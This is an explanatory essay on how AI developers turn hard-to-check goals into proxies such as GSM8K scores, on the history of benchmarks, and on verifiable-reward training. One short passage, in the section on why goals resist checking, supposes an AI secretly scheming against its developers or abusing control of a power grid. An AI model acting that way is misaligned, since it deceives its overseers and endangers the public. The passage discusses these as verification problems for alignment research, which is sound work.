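# Turning goals that cannot be checked into measurable proxies in AI development

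## What does it mean to replace a goal with a measurable proxy?

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard or impossible to measure directly. AI developers rely on proxies constantly because many of their goals are of this kind. For example, they cannot directly measure how helpful or safe a model is, but they can measure the share of test questions it gets right, the ratings users give it, or the points an answer earns against a list of criteria. They then use these numbers to make many decisions, including which research ideas to keep and what to tell customers.

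Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts these numbers so that the outputs improve by some standard. Developers check whether training worked by giving the model a test set, which consists of problems they kept out of the training material. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

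### From "reasons well" to a percentage

Suppose a developer wants a model that reasons well. Two people could watch the same model for a week and disagree about whether it does, so someone has to turn the goal into a measurement procedure. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break such procedures into four parts: an abstract quality to measure (the construct), a task meant to bring it out, a metric for scoring the task, and a claim based on the score. Their example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is answering short word problems, and its metric is exact match, which means the model's final answer must equal the one in the answer key.

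Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues paid contractors to write 8,500 math word problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and set aside about 1,000 of them as the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The model has to work out how many she sold altogether, and it gets the point if its final answer is 72.

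A score of 72 leaves out much of what "reasons well" means. Good reasoning includes weighing unreliable testimony and noticing that a question rests on a false assumption, but "multi-step mathematical reasoning" covers only one part of it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should borrow measurement methods from the social sciences. They think researchers should justify this kind of narrowing but rarely do. In their account, researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to a test, which gives people outside the field no chance to object to the definition. Education researchers disagree even about what mathematical reasoning is, and some makers of maths benchmarks start from problem-solving ability while others start from what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

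Operationalising a construct means defining it by a concrete task and a scoring rule, and GSM8K loses more of what it is meant to measure at this step. Its problems are meant to contain all the information the solver needs and to have one numerical answer. This excludes proofs and any situation in which the hard part is working out what to ask. Scores also depend on skills the benchmark was not meant to measure. Cobbe and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to reading comprehension, and they gave their models a calculator because arithmetic errors were so common.

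Exact match then discards the working, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. How much this matters seems to depend heavily on the problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had maths graduate students grade solutions to 146 competition problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was right 80.1% of the time, but the reasoning was sound only 39.7% of the time. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, and the graders rejected the reasoning behind all 13. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a different result on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where right answers and valid working almost always occurred together. A language model did the grading there, and it may have been more lenient than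 graduate students. Olympiad answers are also easier to guess from a few small cases than to prove, and Guo and colleagues list "solution by guess" as one of their error types. GSM8K problems leave little room for that sort of guessing, so discarding the working probably loses little there.

The metric can also miss good work. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, compares each derivation with the intermediate results in a reference solution. For some models, up to a quarter of the responses with wrong final answers had reached every intermediate result. Grading software can also miss correct answers when they are in an unexpected format. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used a common program that takes the last number in a response as the answer. They checked a subset of models by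 hand and found that this problem made no major difference to their results.

Sometimes a benchmark marks good reasoning wrong because the question or its answer key is flawed. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reproduce a GSM8K question that begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A person who reasons well would point out the contradiction, but a model that did so without giving a number would score zero. Estimates of how common such flaws are vary with how researchers look for them. Cobbe and colleagues put the figure below 2%, based on disagreements between contractors. *KisMATH* (2025), which followed up disagreements between one strong model and the key, found 20 bad items in 1,000. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every sampled question that at least one of several models got wrong and put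 the share at 5%.

The last step is to draw a claim from the score. When OpenAI announced GSM8K, it reported that its system scored 55% on the problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from them. It concluded that the system solved about 90% as many problems as real kids, which is true of those problems. But in the same announcement, OpenAI introduced the result as progress on "commonsense multistep reasoning", which is a much broader ability.

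Claims that models *cannot* reason also read too much into the score. GSM-Symbolic (2025) rewrote 100 GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, found that scores fell across 25 models, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran the test on 20 of those models, all fairly small, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for some of the remaining effect. The paper leaves open whether school maths is a good proxy for reasoning, which statistics on GSM8K scores cannot settle. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is named after. Bean and colleagues seem about right that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school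 maths, and that problems arise when people read it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Why some goals resist checking

A verifier is any procedure that scores an output, such as an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a piece of code, a human grader, or a second language model acting as judge. School arithmetic has a good verifier because its answers are easy to mark. Many goals have no verifier this dependable, and what a developer can do about that depends on the reason.

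People sometimes disagree on the standard itself. Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example, and they found that 47.8% of the benchmarks that define what they measure use a contested definition. Reviewers may disagree, for instance, about whether a model should explain how to pick a lock, because some have hobbyists in mind and others burglars. Hiring a thousand reviewers would give a precise estimate of how opinion divides, but the developer would still have to choose which standard to apply.

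The standard for a mathematical proof is fairly clear, but checking one can take experts a long time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) needed experts to grade proofs as complete, slightly flawed or broken, and reports that grading takes longer as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. Effort can reduce this kind of difficulty. The team trained one model to find faults in proofs and another to check that the faults were real, and in the last two rounds of training these automatic grades replaced the human ones entirely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* wants to separate tasks that are expensive to check from the other kinds, and expects AI to take over the expensive-to-check tasks much sooner.

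Some results arrive too late to guide a decision. Suppose a company builds an AI maths tutor and wants its pupils to be better at maths in ten years. Everyone might agree on the exam to use, and the exam might be cheap. But the company has to decide this spring whether to release the tutor, and the model will be obsolete long before the results come in. So the company uses pupils' scores on a quiz at the end of the lesson as a proxy.

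The hardest case is perhaps the one where the checker knows less than whoever is being checked. A patient can judge whether a doctor was kind much more easily than whether the diagnosis was right. AI developers expect to be in the patient's position when they hand over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to AI systems themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers the job of estimating the probability that the next generation of AI is not secretly scheming against its developers. The paper classes this as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws are worse than ignorance because errors in the same direction don't cancel out when more people look. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about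 experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual research, which humans can check only by thinking about it.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds tasks that are unsafe to verify by their outcome. For example, giving a model control of a power grid would quickly and decisively show whether it would abuse that control, but the test is too dangerous to run.

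### Four uses of one score

People do different things with a proxy once they have it, and how hard they push on it depends on which.

The least intrusive way to use a proxy is to describe a model. Cobbe and colleagues found that one of their smaller models solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. They learned something about the model from comparing these scores, and had done nothing to the model to inflate either one.

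Choosing between models by their scores can favor a model that happens to score well but is worse in other ways. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, describes saving versions of the model at regular intervals and keeping the one with the best overall results on two benchmarks other than GSM8K. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, against 87.6% for the version that was kept, but those runs tended to do worse elsewhere. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would have picked one of them. The risk grows with the number of candidates. Cobbe and colleagues found this when they trained a verifier to pick the best of many attempts at a single problem. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 attempts to pick from, then fell. They attribute the fall to the wider search turning up wrong solutions that the verifier happens to rate highly.

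Training optimizes for a proxy much more strongly than evaluation does. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts earns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) does this with GSM8K. The model tries each problem eight times. An attempt earns 1 point if its final answer matches the key and a further 0.1 if it follows the required layout, and the procedure compares the eight scores to decide which attempts to encourage. Tulu 3 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. GSM8K's training problems are different from those in its test set, but the scoring rule is the same, so a measure first used to evaluate models is now also used to train them.

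How well exact match works as a proxy depends on the goal. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) credits the success of such training in maths and code to rewards that are reliable and that the model cannot directly manipulate. Shao and colleagues call the final answer an "unreliable proxy" for correct reasoning, because flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a valid argument. Both can be right, because the check is reliable for the answer but not for the reasoning the developer wanted. Tulu 3's smaller model improved on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average score across all its developers' tests typically fell when they let training move it further from its starting point. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people make it a target.

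When a company uses benchmark scores to persuade customers or regulators, its people are under pressure to produce good scores, as well as the model. They can choose which benchmarks to publish and how to word the prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who gave every model the same prompt, warn that their GSM8K figures may be lower than those developers report, since a developer can use whichever prompt suits its own model best. They also wrote 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The leading models did about as well on these as on the originals, while many lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse. Wallach and colleagues recommend re-examining a measure whenever it is used for a new purpose, and asking for stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

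Vendrow and colleagues report that by early 2025 top models were scoring around 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped including it in their announcements because its scores no longer distinguished the best models. But researchers were still using it as a reward in 2026.

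## How did benchmarks come to steer AI research?

Since the late 1980s, researchers have been building tests like GSM8K, raising scores on them, and then moving on to harder tests. The practice caught on largely because it made research easier to fund. It also broke a basic rule of statistics, and researchers only later began to work out why it had succeeded anyway.

### Shared tests and research funding

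In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs evaluated the US government's investment in machine translation. He thought the field was prone to "glamour and deceit", because researchers admired theories of language that did little to produce good translations. His evaluation nearly ended US work on the problem for decades. By the mid-1980s, many sponsors were wary of AI research in general, because researchers had often promised more than they could deliver.

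*Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how Charles Wayne got around this distrust. Wayne was a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. For a speech recognition programme in 1986, he had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create shared sets of recordings, and he judged the programme by how well its systems recognised the speech in them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contains about five hours of speech by 630 people, who each read ten sentences. It came split into training and test sets.

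In what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework, all competitors get the same task and training data, and a referee automatically scores their systems on test data they never see. A sponsor who knew nothing about phonetics could understand the result. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, wrote that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and could continue because funders could see progress over time. The tests also changed researchers' habits. Church recalls that some who had objected to a test twice a year ended up evaluating themselves every hour.

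Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a much less favorable account of DARPA's tests. According to the article, a 1987 speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, which helped cause a 25-year slump in AI funding. Both accounts may be partly right, because the same test could embarrass one group of researchers and help another. But sponsors had doubts before the 1987 test, and the statistical methods that scored well did receive funding. By the end of the 1980s DARPA was using common tasks for machine translation, the field Pierce had nearly ended, and it later used them for fingerprint identification and document search.

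### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators took nouns from a database of English words, searched the web for matching pictures, and paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check them. From 2010 to 2017 there was a yearly competition based on part of the collection, in which a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat the other methods by a wide margin. (A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units.)

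Neural networks were an old idea that had gone out of fashion, partly because of earlier benchmarks. In the 1990s a rival method, the support vector machine, recognised handwritten digits about as well, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) attributes their return to favour in 2012 to large labelled datasets and to graphics chips that made big networks practical to train. The theoretical argument about how intelligence works was still unsettled, but the 2012 result was hard to dispute, and researchers in vision, speech and language turned to neural networks and then to making them bigger.

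### How a shared test directs work

Researchers who share a benchmark can agree that a method is an improvement without agreeing on why it works. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which the justification for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best existing score. This rule matters more in AI than it would in physics because AI researchers have little theory that predicts which methods will succeed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that they usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, rather than trying to confirm a prediction. Using a well-known benchmark also reassures readers that the researcher did not pick data to favor the method.

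Shared tests also make methods easy to compare, which lets many more people take part. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million customer ratings and offered $1 million for better predictions of the ratings it had held back. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries. They needed no knowledge of cinema, because the data was a table of customers, films and ratings. One successful technique, matrix factorisation, describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had suggested it for film recommendations as early as 1998, but only its results on the Netflix leaderboard showed that it beat the usual methods. Netflix never used the winning algorithm, so the contest helped research on recommendations more than it helped the product it was meant to improve.

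The people who design a benchmark also decide which problems other researchers can ignore. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, drew on earlier data written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. In that data, one group had supplied the training digits and the other the test digits, so a program had to cope with a change of writers. MNIST's creators removed this difficulty by mixing the two groups' digits. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this was sensible at the time, because it let researchers concentrate on learning itself. Benchmark designers returned to the omitted problem decades later, when programs could read almost every MNIST digit.

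This way of working favours problems that allow steady, measurable progress. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht, whom Lotfi and colleagues quote, compares machine learning to a huge parallel search that fixates on goals "where hill climbing is possible". Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. A researcher with an unusual idea has a harder time, because the new method must compete almost immediately with established ones that people have tuned for years.

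### Why reusing a test should have failed

Statisticians had warned against this practice. A 1973 textbook by Duda, Hart and Stork described the danger of repeatedly refining a program after testing it on the same data, which it called "training on the testing data". Later textbooks recommended setting the test set aside until the end of a project. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets online, and popular ones have been used in tens of thousands of evaluations.

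A model's score on a benchmark of n test items may differ from its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items. For a single model fixed before anyone looks at the test, the typical error is at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point when n = 10,000.

If k models are all fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of their scores is wrong by more than ε is at most k times the bound for a single score, which is 2e^(−2nε²). This probability stays small as long as ε is somewhat bigger than √(log k / n), ignoring constants. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.03, or three percentage points. Because it grows only with the logarithm of k, a million models would raise it to just 0.04 or so. A benchmark can therefore support a huge number of comparisons if nobody uses the scores to design the next model.

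In practice, people use earlier scores. When each model depends on them, the worst-case error grows to about √(k / n), or roughly 0.3 for the same numbers.

For example, suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, choosing every answer by flipping a coin. Each set has an expected score of 50%, and the luckiest will probably score about 52%. The person then reverses all the answers in each set that scored below 50% and makes a final entry by taking a majority vote of all the sets on each question. Each set in the vote now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance. These small advantages add up, so the final entry should score about 60% on this test, though it would still do no better than chance on new questions.

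Researchers keep changes that raise a benchmark score and drop changes that lower it. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score only by luck.

### Why the rankings held up

In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar checked whether this had happened by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran many existing models on the new images. Every model did worse, by an amount equal to about five years of progress in the field.

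The researchers concluded that the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because of repeated testing. If repeated testing had caused the collapse that textbooks predicted, the newest models' scores should have fallen the most on the new images, because those models had benefited from the most earlier scores. Instead, models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one, and gains on the old test went with even larger gains on the new test. Machine learning competitions provide similar evidence. Organisers often rank entrants on one hidden dataset during the contest and choose the winner on another, and the two rankings show little sign of substantial overfitting, which is tuning to a particular test that does not carry over to new data.

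One possible explanation is that researchers mostly publish results that clearly beat the previous record. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt turned this habit into a scoring rule called the Ladder. When someone submits a model, the Ladder reports the new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old record. Blum and Hardt proved that the reported record stays accurate under this rule. The coin flipper from the earlier example would make almost no progress, because nearly all the submissions would get the same reply. I doubt this is the whole explanation, though, because a researcher with the test set on her own computer sees every score, including the ones she never publishes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan present it as one of many possible explanations and say that the theory is still incomplete.

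In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, because scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. On a harder test, all models score lower, but the better ones usually stay ahead. He points out that models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), examines why benchmarking worked at all.

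*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group made as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping its size and number of classes. People had carefully checked ImageNet's labels, whereas software chose ImageNot's pictures from a messy collection of web pages using only their captions. When the group trained the well-known ImageNet models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier models by the same relative amount.

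But keeping the dataset the same size may matter a lot, because rankings can change with the amount of data. Support vector machines kept up with neural networks on the small benchmarks of the 1990s but fell far behind on ImageNet. The evidence supports trusting a ranking for similar problems at a similar scale, but it is a much weaker guide to which method will win ten years later.

Language models make rankings less dependable even in the short run. Everyone in the ImageNet competition trained on the same pictures, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders often can't tell what a model has seen. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test.

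Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Then someone adds two weak models that rank below both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way.

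### What a reliable ranking leaves open

A benchmark can rank models reliably even if its task matters less than people think. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) makes this criticism. Its title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that researchers treat a few finite collections of tasks as measures of general ability, though each collection reflects particular choices about what to include.

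People often described progress on ImageNet, for example, as progress in machine vision, but 118 of its 1,000 competition categories are breeds of dog. Only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The competition included so many breeds because vision researchers wanted to work on telling apart many similar classes. That is a reasonable research problem, but doing well on it doesn't show that a program can make sense of whatever a camera might see.

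In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) ask who gets to make these choices. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. If the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at have few questions about southern Africa, paying for better training data about the region won't raise a company's score, and the company will probably spend the money elsewhere. Researchers who work on less common languages then have trouble getting attention, however good their work is.

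A small group of funders can also influence the choice of tasks. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, and then used o3's scores on it to advertise the model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had to judge the scores without knowing who had paid for the test, though this doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

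Branford and Kraft go further, claiming that many prominent benchmarks achieve nothing except misleading the public and shutting people out. The ImageNet evidence counts against such a sweeping claim, because researchers who followed its rankings found methods that worked elsewhere. Their complaint about the direction of research is stronger. Stable rankings don't address it, because they can show that one model is reliably better than another at English trivia, but not whether English trivia deserved the effort.

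Lotfi and colleagues worry that benchmarks make some ideas hard to keep pursuing. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. Graphics chips are an example from AI, since their designers intended them for video rendering. If researchers drop every idea that doesn't raise today's scores, they may lose some that would have mattered later. An early form of neural machine translation existed by 1997, but it could not compete with the statistical systems that dominated for many years.

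It is hard to say how much of that delay benchmarks caused. Neural translation also needed more data and computing power than anyone had in 1997, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed its value. Another of their examples is attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. It came out of translation research and later helped to predict the shapes of proteins. They credit the idea to a research community with its own problems and standards, but translation was also one of the fields that DARPA had organised around common tasks. The example suggests that a variety of benchmarks may preserve considerable variety in ideas, which is at greater risk when everyone pursues the same few scores.

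### Wearing out and replacing tests

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models, as happened to GSM8K. In 1999, a simple linear program misclassified 12% of the digits in MNIST, and the best entry on the leaderboard misclassified 0.7%. Current methods misclassify about 0.13%, and the few remaining errors reveal little about which method is better. Newer benchmarks have saturated much faster. Models surpassed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that replaced GLUE, less than eighteen months after its release. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026, and the usual response was to make new ones.

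Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of this process. They write a system's score as

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / B

where B is the validity of the benchmark. As B falls, the noise grows, and the same score tells us less about the system. B is a sum over all the questions. A question adds the most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it adds less if developers have trained on it or tuned their systems to it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, every leading model can answer 90 of them, and no model can answer another five. The remaining five do all the work of separating the models, and a couple of lucky guesses could change the order.

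Someone then has to write new questions at the right level. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of this rises at an increasing rate, because very few people have deep expertise, understand how AI models fail and can also write a sound test question. Hiring ten thousand people with less expertise would mostly produce questions that the models can already answer. They also expect private organisations to spend too little on good tests, since much of the benefit goes to regulators, customers and rival researchers who didn't pay for them.

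Their evidence that experts are scarce is too weak to support their argument. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation and benefits if people believe such experts are scarce. The data covers more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. This shows that harder work pays more, but it does not establish their assumption that costs will rise ever faster as AI models improve. The tasks include AI training as well as evaluation, so the pay figures are only indirect evidence about the cost of writing benchmark questions.

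Still, their advice seems sensible. They want test makers to keep current questions secret but to be open about who writes them, how they check for leaks and when they retire old questions. This would revive the practice of hiding test data, which Wayne's speech programme used and researchers gave up when they put their benchmarks online.

Another approach is to change the test along with the models. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for examples that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model with those examples included, and the process repeats. This is meant to keep the test from ever saturating by making it harder as models improve. Hardt's group studied this process mathematically and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

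Suppose, for example, that a model recognises ordinary photographs of dogs but fails on dogs in the snow. People collect many snowy pictures, and the next model handles those but makes mistakes on dogs indoors. They collect indoor pictures, and the model after that gets worse at snow again. Each round fixes the failures found in the last one, yet the model is no better overall. The proof means that a steady supply of new failures does not guarantee better models, though some dynamic benchmarks may avoid getting stuck like this.

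## Does AI improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

School arithmetic became a popular benchmark, and then a popular source of training rewards, largely because a computer can mark it instantly. Many researchers think ease of checking explains why AI has advanced most in areas like maths and programming, where software can check the work, and less where people have to argue about quality. The record mostly supports this explanation, but it is hard to test because progress is also easier to notice where there is an answer key.

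### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei starts by noting that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, you more or less have to add them again. Some are harder to check, such as Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

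He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. The developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

GSM8K meets the first three and, for final answers, the fourth. It fails the fifth, because 71 and 7,000 are equally wrong when the answer key lists 72. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1 meets all five. Any proposed arrangement either fits or doesn't, and a smaller outer hexagon is better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions and keeps improving the best ones, works on problems like this.

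A developer can often make a task easy to check by doing some work in advance. Marking a competition maths problem from scratch takes a good mathematician, but with an answer key, a simple program can mark any number of attempts. Checking code by reading it is slow, so a programmer writes test cases, each with an input and the output it should produce. The tests for a function that sorts names might include an empty list, a repeated name and a name with an accent. They can check every later attempt in seconds, though they only catch the kinds of mistake the programmer thought of. Preparation helps less with some tasks, such as naming a famous Dutch footballer. A list would speed up marking, but somebody would still have to look up the obscure answers.

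Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), frames the question as how far an AI can practise something. He wants an environment where the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei's list doesn't include the first requirement, which rules out a lot of ordinary work. For example, a negotiator can't make the other side forget a first offer the way a coding agent can restore all its files and try again.

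Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, distinguishes between having a definite answer and being easy to check. People often said the first reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, were best at questions with a definite answer, but Toner thinks that isn't quite the right category. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out requires a laboratory. It is easy to check whether a poem meets specific constraints, even though there is no single right poem. Toner expects the training used for reasoning models to work much better on the poem than on the chemistry.

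### How a check becomes training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to train a model. For example, a model might make eight attempts at one maths problem. The attempts differ because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25.

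One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the rest of its group. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Here the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, which gives:

right attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then adjusts the model to make the text in the two right attempts more likely and the text in the six wrong ones less likely, by amounts that depend on these scores. Successes count for more when they are rare. If only one attempt had been right, it would have scored +2.65. If seven had been right, each would have scored +0.38, and the one failure would have scored −2.65.

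If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1 and every attempt differs from it by zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong and the average is 0. In both cases no attempt scores higher than another, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often when problems are much too hard or too easy. A model that can solve a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. If it can solve the problem half the time, there is less than a 1% chance that all eight attempts will get the same mark. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can do, and harder ones as it improves.

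Wei's fifth condition matters because partial credit makes this less of a constraint. A commenter on Toner's post notes that a maths proof earns its reward only at the end, while a program can pass seven tests out of ten. If eight programs all fail overall but each passes between two and seven tests, training can still favour the better ones.

The basic method gives every piece of text in an attempt the same score, so training also encourages any mistakes in a solution that still reaches 72.

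Automatic checking matters mostly because training involves so many attempts. A single pass through 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, produces 80,000 answers to grade. A person who spent five minutes on each answer would need more than three working years. Toner argues that human grading limits a model to as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and that harder tasks need more specialised graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

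### Predicting text as a test that marks itself

Before any of this begins, language models learn from a signal that takes even less work to produce. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each piece from the ones before it. The next piece of text is the correct answer, so nobody has to write one.

The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if p was one half and 2.30 if p was one tenth. The average loss over a whole text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. The model gets feedback on every few letters, whereas in RLVR it may write thousands of words before getting a single score of 0 or 1.

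Good predictors are also good compressors. Storing a piece of text takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques mainly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

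*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for log-perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right piece of text rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, a modest-looking change that accompanied a large difference in ability.

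Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

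This counts against a strong version of verifier's law. Predicting the next piece of text was as easy to check in 2023 as in 2026, but progress was far slower. Ease of checking may be necessary for fast progress of this kind, but it can't explain why the pace changed.

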